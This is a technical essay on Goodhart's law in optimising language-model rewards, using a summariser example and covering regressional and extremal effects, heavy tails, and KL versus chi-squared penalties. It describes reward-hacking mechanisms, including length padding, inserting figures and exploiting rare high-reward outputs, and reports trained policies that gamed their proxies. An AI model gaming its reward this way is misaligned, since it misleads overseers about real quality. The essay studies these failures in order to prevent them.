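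Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* sets out two conditions that the formula requires. The relation must be a straight line with constant scatter, and selection must depend on the predictor alone. Best-of-n satisfies the second condition by construction. The first is an assumption about the summaries and may fail at high scores.

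With normal errors, the correlation quickly becomes low but then falls slowly. In the example, it is about 0.20 among the top 1% and 0.15 among the top 0.01%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that it eventually reaches zero, though "extremely slowly". Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* Goodhart because quality keeps rising as the correlation falls.

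A lower correlation after optimisation doesn't prove that the reward has failed. The slope of the regression line is more informative because it doesn't change under selection on the reward.

Range restriction can also mislead a designer who compares several measures. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, a test used for selection correlates with performance at 0.50, and a second test, not used for selection, correlates at 0.45. Among the top 10% on the selection test, the correlations fall to 0.23 and 0.31, so the better test looks worse. Similarly, a designer who has people rate optimised summaries may find that an unused metric agrees with the ratings better than the reward does, and wrongly replace the reward.

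Selection also changes the features' correlations with one another. Coverage and freedom from repetition were uncorrelated in the rated set, but they correlate at about −0.54 among the top 10% by reward, because a summary weak on one could get into that group only by being strong on the other. Coverage's correlation with quality falls from 0.50 to 0.18, even though its correct weight is still 0.39.

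### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

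*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof that does not assume normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's. Since the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's averages zero or more.

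The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to score highest. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction tracing that figure to an error in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a language model overrates the coverage of every summary of an article by the same amount, the choice among them isn't affected.

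Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average candidate remained on other questions, depending on the task and model, and the rest was luck. When a run reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

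Hu and Tang also show that selection on noise can lower quality in a rewriting loop. In best-of-n, every draft comes from the same policy, so the winner is on average at least as good as an ordinary draft. In a rewriting loop, the alternative is to keep the current version, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than that version. If all the rewrites are equally harmful and their scores differ only by chance, a program that accepts every apparent gain will make the instructions steadily worse while logging each accepted change as an improvement. Hu and Tang prove this for loops that use fresh questions each round. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs, but not in later preregistered runs.

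The winner's curse affects the weights as well as the outputs. Suppose a designer has 16 candidate features that are unrelated to one another. Their true correlations with quality are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.045, which is also the standard error of a correlation estimated from 500 ratings. On average, the feature that looks best will show a correlation of 0.11, but its true correlation will be half that. If the designer keeps this feature and fits its weight on the same ratings, the weight will be about twice as large as it should be.

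An error in a feature's weight matters more once somebody optimises the reward. When the feature is unrelated to the others, selection moves it in proportion to its weight, so a weight twice as large as it should be makes the feature move twice as far. Each unit of that movement also adds twice its real value to the reward. Unlike a judge's random error on a single summary, the error in the weight is the same for every summary the model writes.

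Fitting many weights has a similar effect even without screening. With three features and 500 ratings, a predicted improvement of 1 point yields a true improvement of about 0.99 points on average. With 89 features, the number Gaebler and colleagues fitted, it would yield only about 0.66 points, given the same number of ratings and the same ideal correlation. The discount built into least squares is therefore reliable only when there are many ratings per feature.

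Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and choosing by the result. This corrects the forecast, but it changes the choice only when some estimates are more reliable than others. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing by one proxy and estimating the result with a second whose errors are independent. For the summariser, this would mean having people rate some of the winning summaries afresh. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a run's reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

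### When errors have heavy tails

A normal distribution produces almost no extreme values, and the reassuring results above depend on that. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy tails affect a KL penalty, the usual safeguard against moving too far from the base policy. It assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the finished text and is heavy-tailed with a finite mean over the base policy's outputs. Then for any reward target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence within the budget. If true quality is light-tailed, any gain in such policies' average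 quality over the base policy vanishes as the budget shrinks to zero. These results don't require the error to be independent of quality.

The proof works by making a few extreme outputs slightly less rare. Suppose the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. Outputs that score above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, and their average score is 1,500. A new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average reward is higher by about 15, and the KL divergence is roughly

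$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \times \log 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats},$$

which is less than that of best-of-2. If the policy instead produces outputs that score above a million, once in 100,000 times, the gain is again 15 and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. By contrast, raising the average of a normal reward by 15 standard deviations takes at least 112 nats. In the heavy-tailed case a designer can multiply the KL penalty by any number and the best achievable total is still infinite. Meanwhile 99% or more of the summaries are just as they were.

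The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together under an ordinary penalty, which could still let quality improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a few outputs have enormous rewards, making those outputs more extreme raises the average reward with less KL divergence than improving the rest.

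Heavy-tailed error also undermines selection without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so its probability falls as a power of its size. As selection tightens, average quality rises and then falls back to where it started, and the correlation between quality and score among the selected outputs turns negative. This happens because a poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and a power-law error tends to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to it, so the poor outputs that pass tend to score higher than the good ones.

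### Which features have heavy tails

Shares and fixed-scale ratings cannot have heavy tails, because they are bounded. In the summariser's reward, coverage can be at most 2.7 standard deviations above its mean and freedom from repetition at most 1.25. Counts of words, headings or citations have no natural upper limit. Ratios can also become extremely large if the denominator can get close to zero.

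Length is the best-studied case, because companies that run language models need to predict it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found that the lengths for a single prompt were heavy-tailed, with power-law decay. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robust Length Prediction*. Summaries probably vary less in length than chat answers, but the theorem concerns the rare, very long output.

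Every model has a maximum output length, so strictly speaking no count is heavy-tailed. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes that capping responses brings some length distributions closer to light-tailed. The size of the cap matters. Suppose that once in a million times the summariser gets stuck and repeats itself until it reaches the limit, producing text with average coverage. With a limit of 10,000 words, length adds about 69 points to the reward and repetition subtracts at most 4.75, so the total is nearly 120 standard deviations above average. A policy that does this 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 1.2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If the reward were normal, the gain at that divergence would be at most 0.4 standard deviations. With a limit of 300 words, length adds only 1.5 points, so the same failure would score well below average.

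The weight's sign matters too. If length has a negative weight, runaway summaries get extremely low rewards and an optimiser avoids them.

Taking the logarithm of length also helps, because it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which isn't heavy, but it may not help enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with evenly spread quality and an exponential error, quality stops rising beyond a certain point, although it doesn't fall. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. Clipping each z-score at, say, 3 would bound the reward, but it would also ignore real differences beyond that point.

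Neural reward models may be less exposed to this problem than hand-made sums of counts. Kwa and colleagues used one such model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have needed about 13 nats of KL divergence for a reward gain of less than 0.03.

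Light tails aren't enough for good results either, because the guarantees for light-tailed errors apply only when the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs, but has large, normally distributed errors for middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Strong selection still chooses middling outputs with large errors, because these are more common than outputs good enough to get the same score without error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, because policies optimised for high error may bring out features that people dislike.

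## Leaving the rated outputs: where the fitted relation stops holding

The calculations so far assumed that high-scoring summaries follow the same relation between proxy reward and true quality as the 500 rated ones. The extremal effect occurs when they don't. The fitted line is then wrong for the outputs the optimiser finds, and true quality can fall while the reward keeps rising. This can happen because the relation bends outside the range of the ratings, because the policy's outputs combine features in ways that no rated output did, or because the score omits something raters care about.

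### A relation that bends

Suppose that length is the only feature, that its z-score $z$ is normally distributed on the rated set, and that true quality is

$$Q = z - 0.1z^2.$$

The covariance of $z$ and $Q$ is 1, and the variance of $Q$ is $1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 1.02$, so length correlates with quality at $1/\sqrt{1.02} = 0.99$. Hardly any real reward correlates this strongly with human ratings. But quality peaks at $z = 5$, or 180 words in the running example, and beyond about $z = 10$, or 280 words, a summary is worse than the base policy's average.

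The table shows a policy whose summaries get longer while the spread of their lengths stays the same. Moving the mean of a normally distributed feature by $z$ standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least $z^2/2$.

| Average length (z-score) | KL divergence (nats) | Quality forecast by the fitted line | True quality | Slope of quality on length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
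| 3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 7.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.97 |
| 12 | 72 | 11.9 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −0.99 |

A policy that moved as far as those of Stiennon and colleagues, 14 to 18 nats, entirely by changing length would be just past the peak. Here the slope itself changes and eventually reverses sign, whereas range restriction lowers a correlation without changing the slope.

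The bend is hard to detect from the ratings because the fitted line stays close to the true curve for most rated outputs. The gap between them is $0.1(z^2 - 1)$, which is zero at one standard deviation from the mean and only 0.3 at two. The bend accounts for 2% of the variance in quality. If the ratings were perfectly accurate and only length mattered, the designer could recover the curve exactly by adding a squared term to the regression. This is much harder with realistic ratings. If length correlates with the ratings at 0.545, like the full reward in the earlier sections, the squared term has a standard error of about 0.05 with 500 ratings, and a significance test would detect the bend only about half the time. Even an estimate of exactly 0.1 would have a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.195, which puts the peak anywhere between 2.6 and 100 standard deviations from the mean.

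Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure *model insufficiency*, in which one relation holds everywhere but the designer fitted too simple a version of it. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, where the relation is different in a region that the data never reached. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere. For summaries, the change might come at 160 words, if the app that displays them cuts off anything longer. The base policy exceeds that length, which is four standard deviations above the mean, about once in 32,000 summaries. The chance that the 500 rated summaries include one that long is 1.6%, so no analysis of their ratings is likely to find the cut-off.

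Gao and colleagues also use length as their example of the extremal effect. They report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. They think the extremal effect is the main cause of the fall in quality they measured.

### Ordinary features in unusual combinations

A policy can leave the rated set without pushing any single feature to an extreme. For example, a 120-word summary that covers 45% of the article's main points is two standard deviations above average on length and one below on coverage. About one rated summary in 44 is at least that long, and about one in six has coverage that low. If the two features were independent, about two of the 500 summaries would have both that length and that coverage. But length and coverage correlate at 0.80, so the base policy produces this combination only about once in 20 million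 summaries.

The standard measure of how unusual a combination is, the *Mahalanobis distance*, takes the correlations into account:

$$D^2 = z^\top C^{-1} z.$$

If its freedom from repetition is average, the padded summary has a distance of 4.8. A summary of the same length with coverage one standard deviation above average has a distance of 2.2. Checks on one feature at a time don't detect the difference. Clipping each z-score at 3 limits the damage from heavy tails but would leave the padded summary's score unchanged.

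The ratings therefore provide a lot of evidence about summaries that are long and thorough, or short and thin, but very little about summaries that are long and thin. The sets of weights compared earlier fit the ratings almost equally well, but the rewards they give differ most for these long, thin summaries. If a policy adds 60 words of padding to a summary, the reward rises by 1.5 standard deviations under the correlation weights and falls by 0.5 under the set with a small penalty on length.

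Neural reward models have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward predicts preferences on the outputs people compared and on the optimised policy's outputs. If the policy finds lengths, formats or styles that were rare in the comparisons, the reward has to extrapolate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high reward goes with real quality at first in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data, where superficial features dominate the score.

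A linear reward is simple to extrapolate because each feature can make up for any shortfall in another. Under the regression weights, full coverage is worth about 1.04 points more than average coverage, and coverage can't add any more once the summary contains every main point. Length has a much smaller weight, 0.14, but no upper limit. An extra 150 words of padding is also worth 1.04 points, so a 230-word summary with average coverage scores as well as an 80-word summary that covers everything.

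*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that acts over time. In its example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also gives a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate step, the agent does best by staying there forever. A small weight on a means to an end is enough to keep the agent from pursuing the end, if the agent can keep collecting the reward for the means.

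### What the score leaves out

The summariser's reward does not measure whether the summary is accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest also thinking of the extremal effect as a proxy failing to depend on features that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out a theory of this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In this model, $L$ attributes describe the state of the world, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute uses up resources, and the total used cannot exceed a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and it keeps changing the world so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

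They prove in their first theorem that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. This happens even if the robot isn't hostile to the missing attributes, because they use resources without raising its score.

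The second theorem covers whether the person ends up worse off. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states giving the person at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy it. If the condition holds and the missing attributes can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. If the condition fails, there are exceptions.

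Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Here is one way it could go, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
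|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a unit of the budget yields seven times as much utility when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity, so shifting budget from diversity to revenue raises utility. By the midpoint the two yields are equal, and every later shift lowers utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that a small enough amount of optimisation helps if the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources and the robot never wastes resources. This would explain why a designer who tests a reward with light optimisation may see only improvement.

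A summarisation model under a length limit can fit in more of the article's points by leaving out who said something and how sure they were. For example, "Police suspect that the driver fell asleep" becomes "the driver fell asleep", which covers the same point but may be false.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, finds the main result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that raising any attribute always uses up some of a limited budget. In reality, improving one attribute often improves others. A summariser that learns to read the article more carefully could improve both coverage and accuracy. The objection is fair, though the model does allow every attribute to rise together while part of the budget is unused. A base policy that writes careless summaries has room to improve in this way,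 and the theory becomes relevant when that room runs out. Ratings on a five-point scale also can't become arbitrarily bad, so for a summariser the first theorem is more informative than the second.

### Features that accompany quality without producing it

Suppose the designer notices that good summaries contain more dates, amounts of money and other specific figures, and adds a count of them to the reward. The count has a correlation of 0.40 with quality, but only because the model both includes more figures and writes better summaries when it has understood the article. A policy can raise its score by understanding articles better or by inserting more figures, and inserting figures is much easier.

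This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it affects the methods of fitting weights differently. In the earlier example, regression could discount length because the reward also included coverage, while correlation weights gave length full credit. Regression can't discount the count of figures in the same way because no feature measures the model's understanding, so the count keeps a positive weight however many ratings the designer collects.

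Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several cases by where someone intervenes. Better understanding would be an intervention on the *shared cause*, and it raises both the number of figures and the quality, though the two may correlate less closely afterwards. Inserting figures is *metric manipulation*, which changes only the measure. They compare it to a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

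The designer can't tell from a correlation which of these the policy will do. The abstract of a talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues that what matters is whether improvements in the proxy are matched by improvements in the target, and that optimisation stops being useful when they no longer are. A similar problem arises when employers design pay. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying people on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, and that the size of the loss depends on how the measure and the objective are related.

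The best field evidence on weighted features comes from people rather than language models. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used an app to record how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. They fitted rules that predicted characteristics such as income from behaviour, including the number of calls. They then offered participants money, in one case up to 1,000 shillings, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. A person can raise their predicted income by making more calls without earning any more. When participants knew the rules, the standard method's predictions became 23% worse on average.

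Björkegren and colleagues had also paid people to change particular behaviours, to find out how hard each was to change. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Average talk time was easier to change than how much talk time varied. When the researchers took these differences into account in fitting the weights, disclosing the rules made the predictions only about 8% worse. The method deliberately accepts a somewhat worse fit to the original data so that the weights still work after people respond to them. Participants were knowingly trying to influence the app. A summariser need not be, but training also tends to find the easiest way to a higher score, and adding words is easy.

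### Choosing among drafts and changing the writer

Best-of-n picks a draft that already contains many figures, and among the base policy's drafts, those with more figures still tend to reflect a better understanding of the article. If the relation is linear with a correlation of 0.40, choosing the draft with the most figures out of 16 raises the count by 1.77 standard deviations and true quality by 0.71. Reinforcement learning could raise the count by the same amount by teaching the model to insert figures, which would give the same proxy reward without improving quality at all.

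Best-of-n also never makes an output more than $n$ times as probable as before. The long, thin summaries that the base policy writes once in 20 million samples can therefore appear at most once in about 80,000 under best-of-256. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. As Gao and colleagues point out, best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy. An output that was practically impossible at the start can become the usual one after enough steps.

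The contrast was less clear in their experiments. When they compared the two methods at the same proxy reward instead of the same KL divergence, the results looked fairly similar. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and quality at first but reached a higher peak quality. However, their proxy was a neural network, and a larger network stood in for the human raters. A count of figures or words is probably easier to inflate than a neural network's overall score, so the difference between the methods may be larger for rewards made from simple features.

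### Are the regressional and extremal effects really different?

In both effects, optimising an imperfect proxy selects outputs that are worse than their scores suggest. We can always define the error as the proxy minus the quality and say that the optimiser selected for error. On this view, the extremal effect is just the regressional effect with an error that is harder to handle. In the curved example, the error is $0.1z^2$, and optimisation does select for it.

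*Goodhart Taxonomy* has an example that helps to separate them. A proxy and a quality are jointly normal and correlated, except that no output can fall outside a large circle. Suppose the correlation is 0.545 and the circle has a radius of four standard deviations. The circle excludes only about one output in 650, so the correlation hardly changes. Average quality rises from 1.1 at a proxy score of 2 to about 1.45 at 3, then falls to 1.3 at 3.5 and 0.5 at 3.9. At a score of 4, the edge of the circle, the only possible quality is zero. Strong selection therefore undoes most of what weak selection gained. This happens because of the limit on possible outputs. Without that limit, average quality would keep rising in a straight line, and only the regressional effect would remain.

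*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional effect shouldn't count as Goodhart's law. If seven-foot players are on average better at basketball than shorter ones, height remains as good a guide at the top of the range as it was before, though an imperfect one. The post proposes keeping the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. This disagreement is only about the name, since the post also distinguishes the effects by whether the relation seen in ordinary outputs continues to hold at high scores.

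If the error is independent of quality, selection can't push average quality below its starting point, even when the error has heavy tails. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes this point and adds that the paper leaves out the extremal effect, which it describes as more important overall. A fall below the starting average is therefore a sign that error and quality are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which poor outputs tend to have the largest errors. As selection tightens, average quality falls towards its minimum, and it falls *faster* when the error has a lighter tail. This case is hard to classify because a single formula describes all the outputs, so there is no change of regime. But a line fitted to typical outputs would still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones, so it makes sense to count the case as extremal.

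Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, repeatedly collecting new ratings during training and refitting the reward reduces the loss they attribute mainly to the extremal effect but leaves the regressional loss unchanged. To tell which effect is at work, a designer can have people rate about 50 of the optimised outputs and compare the average with the fitted line's forecast. In the summariser example, that average would have a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations of quality. If the average agrees with the forecast, the shortfall is regressional, and the designer needs features that predict quality better. If it is well below the forecast, the old weights no longer apply to the policy's current outputs.

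## What a measured correlation guarantees

The summariser's reward correlates at 0.545 with ratings of the base policy's summaries. From this correlation alone, the designer can put a limit on how bad the result can be after a given amount of optimisation, but can't predict whether quality will keep rising with the reward or start to fall.

### A lower bound on true quality

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a *correlated proxy* as a reward that has a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy. The first definition excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second excludes any policy that does at least as well as the base policy, such as a summariser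 whose true reward rises far less than its proxy reward.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true quality:

$$\Delta Q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the rise in average proxy reward and $\Delta Q$ is the rise in average true quality, each in standard deviations on the base policy's outputs. The correlation $r$ is also measured on those outputs. The last symbol is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\pi_0$:

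$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence is computed by sampling outputs from the optimised policy, dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging these ratios, and subtracting one. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two policies are identical.

To prove the theorem, let $P$ and $Q$ be the proxy reward and true quality, both standardised on the base policy's outputs. On those outputs, $P - rQ$ has mean zero and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\Delta P - r\Delta Q$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

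This argument holds even if the distributions aren't normal or the relation isn't linear, but it requires that the base policy could in principle produce every output of the optimised policy. Language models usually meet this condition because they give almost any text some probability, but $\chi^2$ can still be enormous if the optimised policy produces text that was extremely rare under the base policy.

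A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$, because $\Delta P$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which is $0.30\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.545$ and $0.50\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.8$.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose the summariser's proxy reward is normally distributed, and a policy shifts it up by $d$ standard deviations without changing its spread or the mix of summaries at each reward level. Then $\Delta P = d$, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$, and $\chi^2 = e^{d^2} - 1$. The table compares the guaranteed change in quality with $rd$, the gain if the relation between reward and quality is a straight line.

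| Shift $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change, $r = 0.545$ | Straight-line gain, $r = 0.545$ | Guaranteed change, $r = 0.8$ | Straight-line gain, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.72 | −0.18 | +0.55 | +0.27 | +0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 8.49 | −1.73 | +0.82 | −0.31 | +1.20 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 53.6 | −7.59 | +1.09 | −2.99 | +1.60 |

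The guarantee reaches zero at a shift of about 0.82 standard deviations (0.33 nats) when the correlation is 0.545, and at 1.34 standard deviations (0.9 nats) when it is 0.8. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 14 and 18 nats.

A negative number in the table means that a correlation of this size can't rule out a fall in quality that large, not that quality will fall. The bound covers every relation between reward and quality that is consistent with the correlation, including very implausible ones. In the previous section's bending example, where length correlated with quality at 0.99, the guarantee ends at a shift of 2.4 standard deviations, but average quality kept rising until 5 and stayed above the base policy's until 10.

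Best-of-n does somewhat better than a uniform shift, because it never makes an output more than $n$ times as probable. Its chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

For the summariser, the correlation guarantees a gain up to best-of-6. For best-of-16, the correlation is compatible with a loss of as much as 0.90 standard deviations, whereas the straight-line calculation gave a gain of 0.96. A designer who uses best-of-16 is therefore relying on the shape of the relation as well as on the correlation.

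The guarantee also depends on how the policy raises the reward. If the features are normally distributed and the policy shifts their averages, $\chi^2 = e^{D^2} - 1$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the shift. Adding 60 words to every summary without covering more of the article raises the regression reward by about three quarters of a standard deviation. But this shift has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, so $\chi^2$ is about 72 billion and the guarantee is useless. The smallest shift that raises the reward by the same amount has a $\chi^2$ of about 0.8, and its guarantee is still slightly above zero.

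### Chi-squared and KL penalties

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximise the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the base policy's outputs. The penalty gets weaker as the correlation $r$ gets stronger. If training raises this objective above its value for the base policy, true quality must have improved.

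The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. An output that has become a million times as probable adds 13.8 to the first average and a million to the second, each multiplied by the output's probability under the policy. A chi-squared penalty so strongly discourages a policy from relying on a few bizarre outputs that it also rules out the trick behind the heavy-tail theorem, as long as the proxy reward has a finite variance. The policy in that example had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy but a $\chi^2$ of about 100,000.

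Laidlaw and colleagues propose a second change for agents that act over many steps. The standard penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation, whereas theirs compares *occupancy measures*, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In one of their tasks, a policy controls insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, for a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, no penalty can guarantee against reward hacking in general.

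For a summariser that writes one output per prompt, the two comparisons are the same. They would differ for an agent that holds a conversation or uses tools, because its actions affect its later inputs.

### Five tasks with and without a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy.

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards average speed, and the true reward depends on commuting time.
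- **Pandemic:** a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- **Insulin:** the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.
- **Chat model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for true quality.

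The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. For each penalty, the researchers report the strength that worked best.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
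| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not trained |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, the controlled car learned to stop on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic flow quickly while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the policies improved on the base policy in all four tasks where it was tested. For traffic and insulin, they achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic they achieved only about a ninth of it.

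For the chat model, the chi-squared and KL penalties differed mainly in reliability. A separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. The median win rates were similar, at 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. But all five chi-squared runs fell between 52% and 54%, while one KL run dropped to 12%.

These results depend on choosing the best penalty strength with the true reward, which a designer doesn't have during training. To make the same choice, the designer would have to pay for ratings of each candidate policy.

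### Training against the worst consistent reward

The theorem gives a valid lower bound, but not the best possible one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, find the one under which a policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In standardised units, the worst-case change in quality is

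$$r\,\Delta P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta P)^2}.$$

The first term is the straight-line gain. The second is the greatest harm that could come from the part of quality the proxy misses. In the earlier best-of-n calculation, that part was independent of the proxy, so selection left its average at zero. A correlation guarantees only that it is *uncorrelated* with the proxy on the base policy's outputs, and a policy can still change its average. The formula subtracts $(\Delta P)^2$ from $\chi^2$ because that much of $\chi^2$ comes from the rise in the proxy.

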